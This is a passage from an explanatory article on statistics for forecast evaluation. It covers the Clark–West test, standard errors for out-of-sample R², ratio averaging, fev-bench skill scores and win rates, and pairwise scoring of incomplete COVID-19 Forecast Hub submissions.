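adjusted difference = (y − baseline)² − (y − model)² + (model − baseline)²

If the predictor is useless, the adjusted difference averages about zero. The analyst tests whether its mean is significantly above zero. Multiplying out the squares shows what the adjustment does:

adjusted difference = 2 × (y − baseline) × (model − baseline)

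The adjusted difference is positive whenever the model departs from the baseline in the same direction as the outcome, however large the departure. Suppose the outcome always departs from the baseline by 1, and the model always predicts a departure of 3 in the right direction. The model's squared error is 4 and the baseline's is 1, so the model's skill is −3. Yet every adjusted difference is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6, so the model easily passes the Clark–West test.

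Like a positive correlation, a significant result is therefore evidence that the predictor contains information, but it does not show that the forecasts as issued beat the baseline. Papers on stock returns often report this test alongside the out-of-sample R². *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* combines forecasts from 13 predictors for 1996–2019 and reports significant improvements on this test, with a one-month R² as high as 5.41%. That figure is the highest from several ways of splitting the data, and extending the data to the end of 2024 reduced the gains.

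### A standard error for out-of-sample R²

When there is no separate test set, analysts usually estimate out-of-sample R² by cross-validation. Hawinkel and colleagues define out-of-sample R² by comparing a forecast of a new outcome with a baseline, the mean of n training outcomes. Like any average of past outcomes, this baseline has an expected squared error of (n + 1)/n times the variance of the outcomes.

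Suppose that 20 outcomes have an estimated variance of 10 (dividing by n − 1) and the cross-validated MSE is 9. The corrected baseline error is 10 × 21/20 = 10.5, and R² is 1 − 9/10.5 = 0.14. Without the correction, R² would be 0.10, or 0.05 if the variance were computed by dividing by n. The correction is negligible for large samples.

Their standard error for R² can be written as

(1 − R²) × √(a² + b² − 2cab)

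where a is the standard error of the forecast's MSE as a fraction of that MSE, b is the same for the baseline, and c is the correlation between the two estimates. For normally distributed outcomes, b is √(2/(n − 1)), or 0.18 with 60 cases. If a is 0.20, c is 0.5 and R² is 0.30, the standard error is 0.7 × 0.19 ≈ 0.13, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.56. Estimating a and c takes more work. Hawinkel and colleagues use nested cross-validation for a and resampling for c.

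In simulations with one predictor and 20 to 100 cases, the method's standard errors tended to be slightly too large, and its 95% intervals contained the true R² at least about 95% of the time. Intervals from ordinary resampling of R² missed the true value too often in some settings. With 1,000 predictors, of which at most ten mattered, the intervals were much wider, and tests based on resampled standard errors produced too many false positives.

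Their real data show how uncertain R² can be. They used the activity of 5,000 genes to predict five traits in 62 rapeseed plants and five in 60 maize plants. Here are five of the ten results:

| Trait | Out-of-sample R² | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rapeseed, width of the eighth leaf | 0.72 | 0.58 to 0.86 |
| Maize, width of a leaf blade | 0.49 | 0.07 to 0.90 |
| Rapeseed, number of seeds | 0.42 | 0.03 to 0.82 |
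| Maize, length of the husk leaf | 0.30 | −0.27 to 0.87 |
| Rapeseed, number of leaves | 0.19 | −0.30 to 0.67 |

Only the first three of the ten traits had an R² significantly above zero. Even the difference between an R² of 0.72 for leaf width and 0.42 for seeds was not significant (p = 0.11). Hawinkel and colleagues recommend comparing two models of the same outcome by testing their MSEs directly. This avoids the ratio, as Wheatcroft also advises.

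### How averaging ratios misleads

Suppose two forecasting methods have these errors on two tasks:

| | Method X | Method Y | X's error / Y's | Y's error / X's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Task 2 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | | | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | | | 1 | 1 |

The average skill is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 whether X is scored with Y as the baseline or Y with X as the baseline. Each method seems 25% worse than the other, for the same reason that two equally good forecasts have negative expected skill in small samples.

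The *geometric mean* of n ratios is the nth root of their product, or equivalently the exponential of their average logarithm. Halving and doubling cancel, so the geometric mean here is 1 whichever method is the baseline. On a single set of outcomes, the choice of baseline can't change which forecast scores higher, but it can when skill scores are averaged over several tasks with the arithmetic mean. If X has errors of 5 and 20 on two tasks and Y has errors of 10 and 10, a baseline with errors of 10 and 10 gives X an average skill of −0.25 and Y a skill of 0. A baseline with errors of 5 and 20 gives X a skill of 0 and Y −0.25. Geometric means keep the ranking independent of the baseline because changing the baseline multiplies every method's result by the same number, so X and Y tie in both cases.

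The geometric mean, in turn, can be dominated by one very small ratio. If a method's error is 10% above the baseline's on nine tasks and 1% of the baseline's on the tenth, the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.69. The method's overall skill is then 0.31, even though it did worse than the baseline on nine of the ten tasks. If its error on any one task were zero, its overall skill would be a perfect 1.

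An average of skill scores cannot include a task on which the baseline makes no errors, because computing the score would mean dividing by zero. *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) reports that the seasonal last-value baseline makes no errors on 663 of the 7,413 tasks in BOOM, a benchmark of software-monitoring data from the company Datadog. The BOOM leaderboard handles those tasks separately.

### Pooling errors or averaging skill scores

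If all the errors are in the same units, an analyst can add them up before dividing. This often gives a very different answer from averaging separate skill scores. Richling, Grieger and Rust (2025), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, illustrate this with 60 invented years of climate forecasts in two equal groups:

| | Forecast's MSE | Baseline's MSE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
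| Group 1 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Group 2 | 2.48 | 2.70 | 0.08 |
| All 60 years | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.13 |

The two skill scores average 0.33, but the pooled skill is 0.13 because it weights each group's score by that group's share of the baseline's total error. Group 2 accounts for 91% of that error, so raising its skill by 0.5 would raise the pooled skill by about 0.46, while the same gain in Group 1 would add less than 0.05.

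Pooling suits someone whose costs depend on the total error, such as an electricity company that has to cover every shortfall. It is less suitable for choosing a general-purpose method, because a few tasks with large errors may determine the result. Averaging skill scores gives each task equal weight, but one very low score can dominate the average because skill has no lower limit. For example, nine scores of 0.5 and one of −9 average −0.45. Taking the geometric mean of the ten error ratios (1 minus each skill score) instead gives a skill of 0.33.

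In cross-validation, too, an analyst can either pool the errors from all the parts or calculate R² for each part and average the results. In simulations by Hawinkel and colleagues, the pooled estimate was unbiased. The average was far too low in small samples when R² for each part was calculated using the variance of that part's outcomes, and some bias remained even with 100 cases. With 20 cases in ten parts, each part has only two outcomes, and if they are nearly equal, R² for that part can be hugely negative.

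### fev-bench: skill and win rates over 100 tasks

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks from 96 datasets in areas such as energy, retail and health. It is mainly meant to compare *pretrained* forecasting models, which learn from large collections of time series and forecast new series without further training. Each model forecasts nine percentiles of every future value, from the 10th to the 90th, and the benchmark scores them with a percentile version of absolute error. The baseline is the seasonal last value.

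The benchmark reports two averages. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the model's error ratios, with each ratio limited to between 0.01 and 100 so that no task can dominate completely. The *win rate* is the percentage of task-by-task comparisons with other models in which the model has the smaller error, counting ties as half a win.

The win rate ignores the size of each win, and it depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Here are the original results next to those in *t0* (2026), a September 2026 paper that added its own two models to the comparison:

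| Model | Skill, 2025 | Win rate, 2025 | Skill, September 2026 | Win rate, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | – | – | 48.7% | 86.8% |
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 91.4% | 47.3% | 81.2% |
| t0-beta | – | – | 46.7% | 78.8% |
| TiRex-2 | – | – | 45.5% | 77.7% |
| TiRex | 42.6% | 83.3% | 42.6% | 69.8% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2% | 79.6% | 42.2% | 65.9% |
| Seasonal last value | 0% | 19.6% | 0% | 12.9% |

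Chronos-2's skill did not change, but its win rate fell by ten percentage points because stronger competitors had arrived. One of them was TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, according to *Foundation or Formula* (2026). TimesFM-3's lead of 1.4 points in skill over Chronos-2 means its typical error was 2.7% smaller (1 − 0.513/0.527).

Win rate and skill score can also disagree about which of two models is better. *TiRex-2* (2026) reports that its model beat Chronos-2 on 51% of the tasks, with a 95% interval of 41% to 60%, but trailed it by 1.8 points in skill. Chronos-2's wins must have been larger on average than its losses.

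In October, *TimeRSI* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reported a skill of 51.2%, higher than any of the 31 published leaderboard entries used for comparison. Its coding agent writes and revises a forecasting procedure around TimesFM-3 for each task, using errors on past data. TimesFM-3 alone scored 49.0% in the same test, so adding the agent reduced the typical error by about 4%.

To see whether a difference between two models could be due to the choice of tasks, Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference. They do this 1,000 times and report the middle 95% of the results. Resampling the difference on the same tasks gives a much more precise comparison than calculating a separate interval for each model. In *Chronos-2* (2026), TimesFM-2.5 has a skill of 42.3% with an interval of 37.9% to 47.4%, and Chronos-2's skill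 of 47.3% lies just inside that interval. A paired test of the same results still gives a p-value below one in a million, because most of the interval's width comes from variation in how predictable the tasks are, which affects both models alike.

The resampling assumes that the tasks are independent, but several use the same source, such as daily, weekly and monthly sales from one grocery chain. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, group the 100 tasks into 39 families and treat each family as one draw. They calculate the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. On fev-bench in November 2026, this difference was 3.6 times the typical gap between adjacent models in the top ten, and none of the nine adjacent pairs differed significantly. ChakraTS and TimesFM-3, in second and third place, had swapped places on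 14 October when an unrelated model joined the leaderboard, although neither model's forecasts had changed.

Of five other leaderboards, all but BOOM gave similar results. BOOM could separate all nine neighbouring pairs if each of its 2,554 series counted as independent, but only five if series from the same domain counted as one source. GIFT-Eval, a popular benchmark with 28 datasets, would need about 48 times as many to detect the typical gap between neighbours, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent cases.

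Confidence intervals also leave out errors unrelated to sampling. Hyndman warns in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* that public benchmark scores are increasingly unreliable because models may have trained on the test data. fev-bench relies on developers to report such overlap, and replaces a model's result on each affected task with that of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. Replacing the results of t0-alpha, an earlier version of t0-beta, on eight tasks lowered its skill from 42.9% to 42.2%.

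### Missing forecasts and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Average scores are also hard to compare when forecasters answer different questions. For example, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths from dozens of teams, but teams joined at different times and skipped some weeks or states.

Skipping hard cases can make a forecaster look much better. Suppose half the weeks are easy and half are hard, and one of two teams forecasts only the easy ones:

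| | Average error, easy weeks | Average error, hard weeks | Average of submitted forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Team P | 8 | 32 | 20 |
| Team Q | 9 | – | 9 |

Dividing each team's average by the baseline's average of 25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives P a skill of 0.20 and Q a skill of 0.64. But P was more accurate than Q in every week for which both made a forecast.

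The Hub's evaluators, Cramer and colleagues, dealt with this in 2022 by comparing teams in pairs. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) explains the method. The error measure is the *weighted interval score*, which combines the width of a forecast's prediction intervals with penalties for outcomes outside them. For each pair of teams, the evaluators average the scores over only the forecasts both teams made, and divide one average by the other. They then take the geometric mean of each team's ratios against all teams, including the baseline and itself, and divide it by the baseline's geometric mean.

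| | Ratio to P | Ratio to Q | Ratio to baseline | Geometric mean | Relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team P | 1 | 8/9 | 20/25 | 0.893 | 0.80 |
| Team Q | 9/8 | 1 | 9/10 | 1.004 | 0.90 |
| Baseline | 25/20 | 10/9 | 1 | 1.116 | 1 |

The final column corresponds to a skill of 0.20 for P and 0.10 for Q, which is the right order. If no forecasts were missing, the method would give each team's average score divided by the baseline's average score.

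Other ways of handling the gaps have different drawbacks. *Deep COVID-19 Forecasting for Multiple States with Data Augmentation* (2023) keeps only teams that submitted at least 90% of the forecasts over nine months, and scores only the cases that all of them covered. This is fair to the remaining teams but can discard a lot of data. If ten teams each independently missed a random 10% of the cases, only about 35% would remain. fev-bench fills gaps left by failed models with the baseline's error, which would give Q an average error of (9 + 40)/2 = 24.5 and a skill of 0.02. This method discourages skipping but treats a missing forecast as a mediocre one.

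Pairwise comparison corrects for how hard the submitted weeks were for everyone else, but it cannot show how a team would have done in the weeks it skipped. If Q's error in the hard weeks would have been 60, its skill over all the weeks would have been −0.38, not 0.10. Teams may be most likely to skip the weeks in which they trust their models least. This mattered in practice at the Hub, which for a time weighted teams in its combined forecast by their relative scores over the previous 12 weeks. A simple check is to compare the baseline's error in the weeks a team submitted with its error in the weeks the team skipped. For Q these are 10 and 40, which shows that its score comes from the easy weeks.
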